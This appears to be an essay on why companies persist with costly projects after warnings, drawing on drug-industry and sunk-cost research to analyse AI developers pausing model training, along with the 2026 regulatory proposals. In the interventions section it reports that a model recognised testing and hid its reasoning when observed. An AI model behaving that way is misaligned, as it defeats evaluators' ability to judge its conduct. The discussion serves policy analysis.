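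Private stakes are easier to observe when companies write them into contracts. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, studied 3,802 drug projects at 42 large companies between 2006 and 2020. Many of these companies tied part of managers' pay to research goals, such as the number of drugs that moved to the next phase. The share of companies that did so rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020, and such goals typically determined about a quarter of performance-based pay.

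Da Rin and colleagues compared drugs that companies had developed themselves with drugs they had licensed from others. At companies with this kind of pay, in-house drugs were less likely than licensed ones to get through Phase II. The pay scheme had no such effect in Phases I and III. They argue that research teams have the greatest information advantage over their superiors at the start of Phase II, so that is when they can most easily push a weak drug forward. This agrees with the model of Kanodia and colleagues, in which managers persist only when they have private information.

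A company might introduce such bonuses because its research was already going badly, but a general decline would probably affect its licensed drugs too, so comparing them with in-house drugs partly controls for this. Sunk-cost bias is also an unlikely explanation, because past spending does not explain why a new bonus scheme would make in-house drugs do worse. Da Rin and colleagues quote Hal Barron, then head of research at the drug company GSK: "If you reward progression, you will get progression."

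The drug studies are therefore good evidence that managers respond to private stakes. They are less helpful for separating the effects of reputation and bias on any particular decision to continue, because both are strongest in the person who started the project.

### AI companies with one product line

These studies cover only drug companies, so applying their findings to AI companies is an analogy. But an AI developer that earns most of its money from one family of models resembles an early-stage drug firm in that it spends in stages, its staff see test results before its investors do, and its managers may have no other product to turn to. If it has already raised a lot of money, it can also start the next stage without convincing new investors, as the early-stage drug firms with more cash could.

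But halting one model rarely threatens an AI developer's survival the way abandoning its only drug threatens a drug firm's. The developer's managers have less to lose from stopping, so *b* should be smaller. The analogy is closest for a developer that has staked its survival on the next model.

A founder who owns 30% of a company bears $300 million of a $1 billion loss, so continuing is worthwhile for him only if his private stake is more than $300 million, compared with $10 million for an executive who owns 1%. The founder's private stake could still be that large if stopping meant losing control of the company or the chance to be the first to build a historic technology.

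Whether managers' private stakes affect the decision also depends on the kind of warning. In the base example, a private benefit of $1.5 billion changes the decision only when the chance of success is between 25% and 40%. Above 40%, the company itself gains by continuing. A failed cancer trial usually makes a drug less valuable to its owner, but a safety warning may leave a model's commercial prospects intact, in which case the company would continue even if its managers had no private stakes. Private stakes therefore better explain why a company persists with a disappointing model than why it releases a dangerous one that sells well.

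Managers' private stakes may affect whether anyone hears about a danger. Da Rin and colleagues cite a review by the drug company AstraZeneca of 28 projects that failed in Phase II because the drug did not work well enough. Five of them had entered that phase on weak evidence, and the review suggested that targets for the number of projects moved forward may have been one reason. An AI company that ties bonuses to release dates would give its staff a similar reason to accept a thin safety test. The results may be worse than in medicine, where a regulator has to approve a drug before the company can sell it, because an AI developer that judges its own tests could carry the mistake through to release.

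### Losing face and gaining it

Managers sometimes argue that a company would lose face by stopping. This is a forward-looking reason if stopping would actually harm the company, for example by losing the trust of customers who had planned around a release. Duke Fuqua's *The Power and Peril of CEO Promises*, an article about research on chief executives' public commitments, defines these promises as commitments specific enough that breaking them would damage the company's credibility. A chief executive who announces a release date therefore makes delay more harmful to the company.

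Suppose breaking the promise would cost the company in the base example $1.5 billion in lost business. Continuing avoids this loss only if the project succeeds, as with customers who would stay only for a finished model. Continuing is then worth −1 − 0.7 × 1.5 = −$2.05 billion, and stopping is worth −$1.5 billion, so the company should stop. The promise lowers the break-even chance of success only from 40% to about 35%. A manager may still prefer to continue if she expects to leave before the failure becomes public.

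A company can also gain a reputation by stopping. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and halt a model after a serious warning 80% of the time, while the careless half do so 20% of the time. An outsider who sees a developer halt should raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to 80%, or lower it to 20% if the developer carries on. Customers who need a reliable supplier, and researchers who care about safety, might prefer the developer that stopped.

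Halting after a warning improves a company's reputation for responsibility only if outsiders know about the warning, since otherwise the halt may look like a technical failure. It also works better when stopping is expensive, because a careless company can easily copy a short pause, and a company whose model is selling badly can cancel it and claim to be acting responsibly. The gain also depends on whose opinion the company values, because investors may punish a delay that customers admire.

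Stopping may make a manager look less far-sighted but more honest. In Kanodia and colleagues' model, only foresight affects his reputation, so he persists to hide what he failed to foresee. If the warning is already public, stopping does no further damage to his reputation for foresight but can still improve his reputation for honesty. Publishing a warning could then turn his concern for his reputation from a reason to continue into a reason to stop.

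## Tests that tell the reasons apart

Managers who suspect sunk-cost bias often ask, "Would we start this project today?" In the base example, this test gives the wrong answer. Before the warning, when the chance of success is 60%, a company starting from nothing would spend $12 billion to earn an expected $6 billion, so it would not start. But a company that has already spent $8 billion needs to spend only $4 billion more to earn the same expected $6 billion, so it gains $2 billion on average by finishing.

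Even a project certain to earn $10 billion would fail the start-today test, though finishing it would bring in $6 billion more than the remaining cost. The test rightly ignores the money already spent, but it also ignores the work that money bought. In *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, Northcraft and Wolf (1984) describe how past spending affects the rate of return on future spending. In the example, the remaining $4 billion has an expected return of 50%, while spending $12 billion from scratch has an expected loss of half the money. The gap between these returns widens as the project nears completion, so the test is most misleading late in development, when many safety warnings arrive.

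The question can also mislead when the answer is yes. Suppose new methods would let the company build the same model from scratch for $3 billion. Starting today would be worth $3 billion at a 60% chance of success, while finishing the old model would still be worth only $2 billion. The company should scrap its half-finished work and start again.

A better test is to ask whether an outsider who received the half-finished project for free would continue it. The outsider would continue at a 60% chance of success and stop at 30%, and both decisions are correct. The outsider has to take over everything that affects the future, including the staff, contracts, customers and rivals. If stopping would cost the company $1.5 billion in penalties and lost staff, it should continue at 30%, but an outsider who received the model without those obligations would drop it. The outsider should ignore the $8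 billion already spent and the previous manager's need to defend spending it.

The answer to this question shows what the company should do in its own interest, but not why it did something else. If the outsider would stop and the company carries on, its managers may be biased, protecting their careers, or misjudging the odds.

### What each reason would lead one to expect

Persisting for longer than seems sensible does not prove that a company is biased. In *The impact of learning and overconfidence on entrepreneurial entry and exit*, Chen, Croson and colleagues use a computer model of entrepreneurs who keep learning about their prospects to argue that such learning may also lead people to enter too many markets and stay too long. Camerer and Weber (1999), in *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment*, argue that researchers must account for such alternatives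 before they can establish escalation as a separate phenomenon. They re-examined the data on basketball teams that stick with early draft picks. After testing other explanations, they still found escalation, but it was weaker and did not last as long.

A company's response to a change in one of its circumstances is more informative. For each reason a company might have for continuing, the table shows whether each of five changes would make the company more or less willing to carry on without a pause.

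| Change | Sunk-cost bias | Competitors | Cost of stopping and option value | Managers' private stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past spending rises but prospects stay the same | Usually more willing | No change | No change | More willing if others judge a costlier failure more harshly |
| A rival credibly stops | No change | Less willing | Slightly less willing | Little change |
| A new manager takes over | Less willing if the old one was defending her own choice | No change | No change | Less willing unless the new manager has a similar stake |
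| The warning and the decision become public | No clear change | Less willing if rivals respond by slowing down | Depends on customers and investors | Less willing if the manager was hiding a mistake |
| Pausing and restarting become cheaper | Little change | Little change unless the pause is short | Less willing | Little change |

**Past spending rises.** Suppose a supplier sends the company a late bill for $1 billion of finished work. The remaining cost and the chance of success are the same as before, so a company that is continuing because it fears its rivals or contract penalties has no reason to change its plans. A biased manager has more to recover and will usually be more reluctant to stop. So will an unbiased manager whose board blames her for the total loss. The test also requires that the bill reveal nothing new about the project's prospects, because evidence that the remaining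 work would cost more would be a good reason to reconsider.

The table uses the word "usually" because past spending can also make people less willing to continue. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (2022), Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found that people who had initially invested more of their money were less likely to continue, although the study reproduced the usual bias when the decisions were hypothetical. They suggest that people were reluctant to continue because they disliked risk or losses and considered each choice in isolation. A company that becomes less willing to continue after a late bill may therefore also be giving weight to past spending.

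**A rival stops.** In the earlier example of two companies facing a shared danger, a company that was continuing only because its rival would deploy should hold back once it believes the rival has stopped. The test is harder to interpret if the rival's withdrawal also makes the product more profitable, because that may give the company a new reason to continue. In the base example after the warning, it would have such a reason if its earnings on success rose from $10 billion to more than $13.3 billion.

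A rival's withdrawal also leaves customers with fewer places to go during a delay, so a developer loses slightly less by stopping. It doesn't change how much the developer has already spent. A manager's job and pay also stay much the same, though she may find stopping less embarrassing after a competitor has done so.

**A new manager takes over.** A new manager faces the same competitors and contracts as the old one, so if they were the real reason for continuing, she should continue too. She has no earlier choice to defend, either to herself or to the board, so a change of course suggests that the old manager continued because of bias or reputation, but it doesn't show which. A new manager may also continue simply because she hates waste, or because her bonus depends on the release. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this idea in a working organisation and found only conditional support for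 the claim that separating the first decision from later ones reduces escalation.

**The warning and the decision become public.** A manager who was continuing in order to hide a mistake no longer has that reason. Rivals who can see a pause may also be more willing to pause themselves. But publicity may bring lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, which change what the company stands to gain, so a company that stops after the news comes out may be responding to those. The effect of publicity on bias is unclear, because a manager who feels watched may become more careful or more stubborn.

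**Pausing becomes cheaper.** A company that carries on to avoid an expensive restart, as in the theory O'Brien and Folta (2009) tested, loses that reason when restarting becomes cheap. In the base example after the warning, penalties and lost staff justify continuing only if they exceed $1 billion. If a cloud provider agreed to suspend the contract, cutting the cost of stopping to $500 million, and the company still carried on, the penalties would not explain its decision. A race might, since a rival can overtake during a long pause even if pausing costs little. A biased manager might accept a cheap pause because it keeps the half-trained model intact and avoids a write-off, so agreeing to pause does not prove she is unbiased.

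None of these changes isolates sunk-cost bias. Past spending and a change of manager come closest, but concern for reputation predicts much the same response to both. Bias becomes the most likely explanation if the late bill makes the manager more determined to finish even when the warning is already public, the board knows the bill was not her fault, and her pay does not depend on the project. Such cases are rare, which is why Guenzel had to look for mergers whose cost had changed by chance.

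### When the bias is in the forecast

All of these tests are harder to interpret when the manager's estimate of success is biased. In the base example, a manager who puts the chance of success after the warning at 45% instead of 30% will think continuing is worthwhile. If she asks herself what an outsider would do with the project, she will use the same 45% and feel justified in continuing.

In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin had business students and middle managers consider launching an improved valve for trucks. In the scenario, a production problem that nobody could fix had left the valve's market share far below the forecast after two years on sale. Participants saw an estimate of what the valve would earn if the company continued, and a larger sum that the company was certain to receive if it withdrew the valve and sold the equipment. Still, 68 of the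 130 people in the final sample (52%) chose to continue. In an earlier study with a similar case, all 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop.

Some participants had made the decision to launch, and had heard that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. Others had only given an anonymous opinion before their boss decided. Those who had made the decision were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how promising each participant now thought the product was. Participants' first impressions mattered more. Those who had been more hopeful at the start rated the same new market figures more favourably. Participants also gave less importance to whichever factors had disappointed them. A new manager who had always believed in a project may therefore be no better at judging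 it than the manager she replaces.

People may also inflate a forecast to excuse a decision to continue that they have already made. Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, returned to the story of the plane invisible to radar. They told some students that a marketing department with an accurate record put the plane's chance of success at 34%, whether or not the company had already spent money on it.

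| Chance of success | Would invest, project 90% complete | Would invest, nothing spent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as 34% | 26 of 37 (70%) | 11 of 38 (29%) |
| Not stated | 24 of 37 (65%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |

When the chance of success was stated, the two groups' own estimates of it were almost the same (37% and 35%), but the gap in willingness to invest remained large. So an inflated forecast was not necessary for the effect. However, the two groups were still not offered the same plane, which was also a weakness of the original experiment.

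In a second experiment with 230 students, Arkes and Hutzel asked some to estimate the chance of success before they decided whether to invest, and others afterwards. The estimates averaged 50% before the decision and 57% after it. In the base example, an extra seven points would add $700 million to expected earnings, enough to make a project with a 35% chance of success look worth finishing.

This result also weakens the conclusion of Biyalogorsky and colleagues, who measured people's updated beliefs after those people had decided whether to continue. Some of the optimism that seemed to cause the decision may have been a way of justifying it. Both processes may occur, and researchers cannot tell them apart using a forecast that a manager writes after deciding.

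Elfenbein and colleagues ran an experiment that can show whether delay comes from beliefs or from choices. Owners in the experiment closed low-profit firms later than theory recommends. As the results came in, both the owners and the advisers, who had no stake in the firm, reported how likely they thought it was that the firm was profitable.

Elfenbein and colleagues found that the owners' decisions were nearly optimal given what they believed, so most of the error was in their beliefs. Owners and advisers reacted about equally to good results, and the gap between their beliefs came entirely from their reactions to bad ones. The people with the most lopsided reactions were more likely never to close a low-profit firm.

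The owners' choices differed too, because they wanted to be more certain than the advisers that a firm was unprofitable before closing it. Decisions could still have been nearly optimal if the advisers were slightly too quick to recommend closing, which would have offset their own milder optimism.

No participant could turn a low-profit firm into a high-profit one, so confidence in their own ability cannot explain the delay. The managers of an AI project can improve it, which gives them another reason for hope and another way to explain away a bad result. However, an experiment by Yu with 422 adults, some of them entrepreneurs, challenges the view that optimism and attitudes to risk explain when people close a failing venture. Beliefs may therefore matter more in some settings than in others.

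Sunk-cost bias can make managers' forecasts too high, but so can a stake in the profits or a good first impression. Asking people with no stake to judge the same evidence would show whether the managers' forecasts are unusually high, but finding the cause would take further tests.

### Evidence from outside and inside the company

Outsiders can see a company's releases, published test results, announced pauses and leadership, as well as what its rivals say they are doing. They can therefore tell whether its conduct changed after a rival stopped or a new chief executive arrived. They can rarely calculate whether continuing was worthwhile, because they do not know the remaining cost, the chance of success or the terms of the contracts. Employees and auditors with access to those figures can do the calculation, but they cannot observe motives directly, and the chief executive may not know her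 own motives.

Some records would make the evidence much better.

| Record | What it would help to show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts dated before the warning | Whether managers gave the warning its proper weight | Early forecasts may already be too hopeful |
| Written stopping criteria | Whether the company changed its standard after seeing the result | Managers may set criteria that no result would meet |
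| Estimates by people with no stake | Whether the managers' hopes raised their forecast | People outside the project may know less |
| Contracts and estimates of the cost of a pause | Whether stopping was really expensive | The company can choose high estimates |
| Pay and bonus terms | How much managers stood to gain by continuing | They do not capture reputation or ambition |

A forecast would be most useful if managers wrote down in advance what each test result would mean. Suppose they write before a test that failure would lower the project's chance of success from 60% to 30%. If the test fails and they then put the chance at 45%, they need to point to other evidence for the extra 15 points. They may have some, so the record should include the date and reason for every revision.

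A single project cannot show whether a company's forecasts are generally too high. If a company gave each of 20 projects a 60% chance of success and its forecasts were accurate, about 12 should succeed, and seven or fewer would succeed only about 2% of the time. Few AI developers have trained 20 frontier models, but they could do the same check on smaller forecasts, such as predictions of test scores, costs and completion dates.

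Stopping criteria are useful evidence even when managers ignore them. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found that senior executives stayed committed to failing products, and that better information and stopping rules they had set themselves did little to reduce this bias. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recount that some simply ignored their own rule. An auditor who found such a rule would know that the company had changed its mind, and could ask whether anything relevant had happened between setting the rule and breaking it. A rival's unexpected release might justify the change, but the failed test that the rule was meant to cover would not.

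### When several reasons are present

Most real decisions probably have more than one cause. Suppose that, after the warning in the base example, stopping would cost the company $600 million in penalties. The manager overestimates the chance of success at 35%, which adds $500 million to her estimate of the company's expected earnings. She also has a private stake that affects her decision as much as another $600 million of company profit would. If she owns 1% of the shares, that stake is worth $6 million to her.

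| Reasons present | How much better continuing looks to the manager than stopping |
|---|---|
| None | −$1 billion |
| Inflated forecast only | −$500 million |
| Cost of stopping only | −$400 million |
| Private stake only | −$400 million |
| Inflated forecast and cost of stopping | +$100 million |
| Inflated forecast and private stake | +$100 million |
| Cost of stopping and private stake | +$200 million |
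| All three | +$700 million |

Any two of the manager's three reasons would make her continue, but no single one would. An investigator who discovered her private stake, one of the three, might call it the cause, and she could truthfully reply that she would have carried on without it. Both would overlook that she would stop only if at least two of the reasons were removed.

It is better to begin by adding up the reasons an unbiased company would have to continue, including the cost of stopping, the option value of further work and the likely conduct of rivals. If those are enough, continuing was in the company's interest, even if its managers were also biased. Here the only such reason is the $600 million in penalties, which leaves continuing $400 million worse than stopping. Bias and private stakes have to account for that shortfall, and the tests above can help to divide it between them.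 A safety warning that leaves the product as profitable as before creates no such shortfall. When the estimates are too rough to show whether there is a shortfall, an observer should leave the question open.

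## Matching interventions to the reason for continuing

An intervention changes a decision only if it acts on something the decision depends on. Handing a project to a new manager may end it if the previous managers carried on because they could not bear to write off $8 billion. But if they carried on because a rival would release the same model first, the new manager faces the same rival and will probably make the same choice. A badly matched intervention can also do harm, as a bank found when it tried to stop its loan officers from clinging to bad loans.

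### Against bias

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several remedies in a laboratory experiment on people whose investment had gone badly. People let go more easily if they had set in advance a minimum result below which they would change course. Judging them on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out also helped, as did making failure less threatening. The last two remedies address the fear of blame, so they may help a manager who is protecting her career as much as one who hates waste.

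AI companies' version of the minimum result is the if-then commitment, a promise to have particular safeguards in place before going further if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, concedes that these commitments are often vague and come with little justification. He defends them as first versions that companies can improve as they would a product, and suggests that critics look at how often companies revise them. The timing of revisions matters more than their number for curbing bias. A company may loosen a criterion before a test because it has learned something, but if it does so after failing the test, it may just want to continue. The executives studied by Boulding and colleagues often stayed committed despite stopping rules they had set themselves, so someone other than a company's executives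 should control its criteria.

A criterion written as a fixed chance of success can also go wrong because the break-even chance falls as the project nears completion. In the base example, a company that kept to a 40% minimum with only $1 billion left to spend would cancel at 30%, although finishing would be worth +$2 billion. The criterion should account for the remaining cost, or be based on something that stays the same throughout the project, such as how much danger to the public the company will accept.

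A second remedy is to let a different person decide whether to continue. Guenzel's merger study gives this some support, since the effect of past costs was weaker under a new chief executive. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examines a bank that watched a loan more closely or gave it to a different decision-maker when the borrower's risk rating worsened. These safeguards had some of the intended effect, but loan officers also became reluctant to lower a rating when doing so would trigger them.

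The benefit of handing troubled projects to a better decision-maker can disappear if managers hide problems to keep control. Suppose 100 projects deserve to end. If managers keep control, they admit that 90 are in trouble and stop half of those, or 45. If they lose control of any project they admit is in trouble, they admit only 50, and a better decision-maker who stops 80% of those stops only 40. An AI company that takes a project away from its leader after a failed safety test gives her the same reason to call the failure minor, so someone outside the project should run the test and decide whether the model failed.

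The third remedy concerns wording. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, start from the idea that bad news makes people want to act. They cite an experiment by Zeelenberg and colleagues about two football coaches whose teams both lost 3–0. One coach had fielded three new players and the other had changed nothing. Most participants (78%) thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret, but only 31% thought so when told that the teams had also lost their previous matches.

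Feldman and Wong then ran four experiments based on the radar-plane story. In one version, the project would end unless the manager took action to authorise more money. In the other, the budget was already in place and the project would continue unless she took action to stop it. Participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Average if continuing was the action | Average if stopping was the action |
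|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 students in Hong Kong | 57 | 40 |
| 2 | 166 Americans recruited online | 54 | 45 |
| 3 | 299 Americans recruited online | 50 | 39 |
| 4, after time to reflect | 229 people | 54 | 44 |

The difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant by itself, but the effect was in the same direction in all four experiments. The combined effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). The typical person who saw continuing as the action was more willing to continue than about 64% of those who saw stopping as the action.

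Many companies require a manager to approve each new stage of a project, so the project ends if nobody signs. This resembles the version of the experiments in which continuing was the action, where people were keener to continue. A committee that has just seen a failed test might do better to vote on an order to pause, with a list of work to do during the pause. The gain may be small, however. The third and fourth experiments included a neutral version that did not say which choice was the action, and its results were close to those of the version in which stopping was the action. Rewording therefore helps mainly where the existing procedure makes continuing look like the active choice. The decisions in the experiments were also imaginary, and requiring approval at least prevents a project from continuing because nobody has reviewed it.

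None of these remedies works on a company that continues because of its rivals. In the earlier example of a shared danger, a company that is sure its rival will deploy does better by deploying first, no matter who makes the decision or how the choice is worded.

Companies are likely to loosen written criteria too. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. That exception makes sense for a company in a race, but a manager who wants to continue for other reasons can also use it as a justification. A company that keeps such an exception should have to show that a rival has actually released the system and that matching it would leave the company better off.

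### Against the cost of stopping

A company can make a later pause cheaper, but it has to arrange this before it spends the money. In the earlier example, stopping after the warning would cost $1.5 billion in penalties and lost staff, so the company continues and loses $1 billion. If its chip contract let it suspend work and it kept the team busy on other projects, stopping might cost only $300 million. The company would then stop and save $700 million. Paying $200 million for the right to suspend would be worthwhile if the company put the chance of such a warning above about 29%.

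Some of the benefit of an easy pause goes to the public, so a company that ignores harm to outsiders will value this right too little. A regulator might reasonably require suspension terms in contracts for the largest training runs. A company is also freer to delay if it sells customers access to "our best current model" than if it has promised them a new model by a certain date.

The cheapest time to pause is before an expensive stage begins. The AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building such a model. Anthropic also moved engineers to safety and security work while smaller research projects continued, which is one way to keep a team together.

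A company that can restart easily can also restart too soon. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. A written restart condition, checked by an outsider, would answer part of this objection.

If a company continues because of sunk-cost bias, its managers may use a cheap pause to avoid cancelling the project. Keeping a team ready at $50 million a month costs $600 million a year, and a manager who hates waste may pay that for a project that nobody will ever resume. If a company continues because it is racing a rival, it will not use its right to suspend, because suspending would stop its bills but not its rival's progress.

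### Against uncertainty

A pause to study a model is useful only if the tests can find the danger, but they do not need to be perfect. In the earlier example, the model had a 10% chance of a $40 billion flaw, and a $1 billion pause was certain to reveal it. The pause would still be worth its cost to society if it caught only three in ten such flaws.

Tests may not be able to do even that. Rodriguez reports that, according to outside testers, OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. More days of the same tests may add little, but a new kind of test could add a lot.

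An advantage of a fixed waiting period is that nobody has to declare a model unsafe to start one. Every qualifying model has to wait, so waiting doesn't disgrace its manager or reveal anything bad about the company. Anthropic is trying a short version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of work, which is difficult because a tool that helps researchers understand a model may also help them improve it.

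A fixed waiting period ends on schedule even if no one has an answer. Managers who are explaining away a bad result will use the time to find better explanations. And if one company waits while its rivals do not, it gives them a head start.

Sharing test results reduces the uncertainty more directly. If one developer finds a flaw that comes from a common training method, its rivals can check their own models for it. Sharing also helps a company decide whether to stand aside, which depends on whether its rivals' models are as dangerous as its own. But a company that publishes a failure embarrasses itself and gives away what it learned, while the benefit goes to everyone else. Companies will therefore tend to share too little voluntarily, which is an argument for a legal duty to report serious failures.

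### Against managers' private stakes

The executive in the earlier example, who owns 1% of the company and would lose a job worth $15 million by stopping, is $5 million better off if she continues. If the board promised her $10 million for ending the project for a good reason, she would prefer to stop. The same payment would not tempt her to cancel a good project, because before the warning, continuing is worth $20 million to her as a shareholder on top of her job. The $10 million payment saves $1 billion, though shareholders may dislike paying for failure. It also makes a bad outcome less threatening, which Simonson and Staw found helpful.

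Money is less useful when a developer continues for fear of looking foolish. Publishing the warning promptly works better, because the manager in Kanodia and colleagues' model persists only while he has something to hide.

But managers who know that failures will become public may avoid looking for them, as the bank's loan officers avoided lowering ratings. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify which tests a company must run as well as which results it must publish. Anthropic proposed rules of this kind in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require developers of the most capable models to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

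Companies can fairly easily write reports that make them look safer than they are. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it, and complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document for a Californian law while keeping another for its own use. An evaluator inside the company is harder to fool. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

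Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi reports that they get less access than promised because companies also want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators are also less independent if the company can decline to renew their contracts, because they then have a private stake of their own. It would be better for an agency or an industry fund to pay them.

Disclosure can backfire if a company is continuing because it is in a race. Rivals can use a published warning about a model's hacking ability to judge how far the company has got, and a rival that thinks it is falling behind may speed up. An evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting the details to a government agency and publishing only whether the company met its criteria.

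### Against competition

The leaders of the largest AI companies say that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin says they see the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. If they are right, a remedy has to change what each company expects its rivals to do, or what it gains by being first.

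A rule can achieve this without stopping every violation. In the earlier example, a company with one rival prefers to hold back once it thinks the rival has less than a 25% chance of deploying. With three independent rivals, the chance that at least one deploys has to stay below 25%, so each must have less than about a 9% chance of breaking the rule. Enforcement therefore has to be stricter when there are more developers.

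#### Two proposals and an accord

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that developers must slow down, but he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He proposes five principles for an American federal law, and UA.News sets out the details.

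| Principle | What it would require | Reason for continuing that it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training a leading model, before using it inside the company and before releasing it, plus public reports of serious incidents | Uncertainty, and managers' motive to hide bad news |
| Testing and audits | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model that is too dangerous | Any reason, since the company no longer decides alone |
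| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts inside the company with access like an employee's | Managers' private stakes, and distrust between rivals |
| Waiting period | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, which an agency could extend | Uncertainty and competition |
| Capability thresholds | No training or deployment of models above a set level of ability without matching safeguards | Competition |

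The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people taking part. It could reduce the pressure to race, because a company that waits would know that its rivals must wait too. It might also let a trailing developer catch up, if that developer's model is not a big enough advance to trigger the wait. This may worry the leader, but it also makes arriving first less valuable, as a shared prize would.

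For the fifth principle, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies may use to make models more capable, but prefers thresholds based on what the models can do. Computing power is easier for an inspector to measure, but a model's abilities are more closely tied to the danger, and ability thresholds reward companies that find better safeguards by letting them go further.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal later the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, starting with evidence that people can still monitor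 what the model is doing. They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it.

They propose to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Publishing perplexity figures would help rivals judge how close each of them is to a threshold. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

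The two proposals differ most over who would enforce the limits. Amodei wants a law with an agency that can block a model. Altman and Brockman want shared standards, but Diario TI notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that did not comply. Enforcement matters because the companies already agree that caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI, which paused training of its latest models in September 2026, says that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", and a standard without a penalty leaves companies that follow it at the same disadvantage.

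The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding.

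Whether a voluntary accord can work depends on how much companies expect to lose by racing. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a company gains by signing an accord and then breaking it if the expected loss is low. If the loss is high enough to make mutual restraint stable, an accord could be enough, since it only has to convince each company that the others intend to keep it. An outside auditor would help if the other signatories could see the findings, but not if the auditor reported only to the company's own board.

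#### A pause agreed between companies

If the largest developers believe they should all slow down, the simplest solution seems to be an agreement to do so, but antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. A shared pause could protect the public, but it would also let each company keep selling its older models without fear that a competitor will release a better one. A regulator might find it hard to tell which of these the companies intended.

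Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes this part of the plan as an antitrust waiver that would let companies agree to limit the rate of progress. Such a waiver would be safest if it covered only testing standards and the length of waiting periods, excluded prices and customers, and required an agency to be present at the talks. A law that imposes the pause avoids most of the problem, because each company is obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. A company can also pause on its own and announce it, hoping that others follow.

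#### Checking that rivals comply

The same column compares limits on AI with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not cover underground tests, which they could not detect that way. Satellites could count the missiles that later agreements capped. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

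The comparison is a strong objection to a treaty that relies on distant observation. It is weaker against a national law, because the government can require companies to admit inspectors. Embedded evaluators could see what a training run is for, and records of chip use would show roughly how large it is. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, so nobody can confirm the delay. An evaluator with access to the company's plans could have confirmed it.

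#### Liability and shared prizes

Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes. Tan's calculation shows that a large enough penalty can deter even a racing company, because the penalty falls only on the company that deployed the system. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new safety rules, so that a company that failed to take reasonable care would be responsible for harm even if it had complied with the rules. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a lighter approach that relies on the courts to compensate people for actual harm and requires developers to disclose how they handle risk, without regulating how they build their models. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years.

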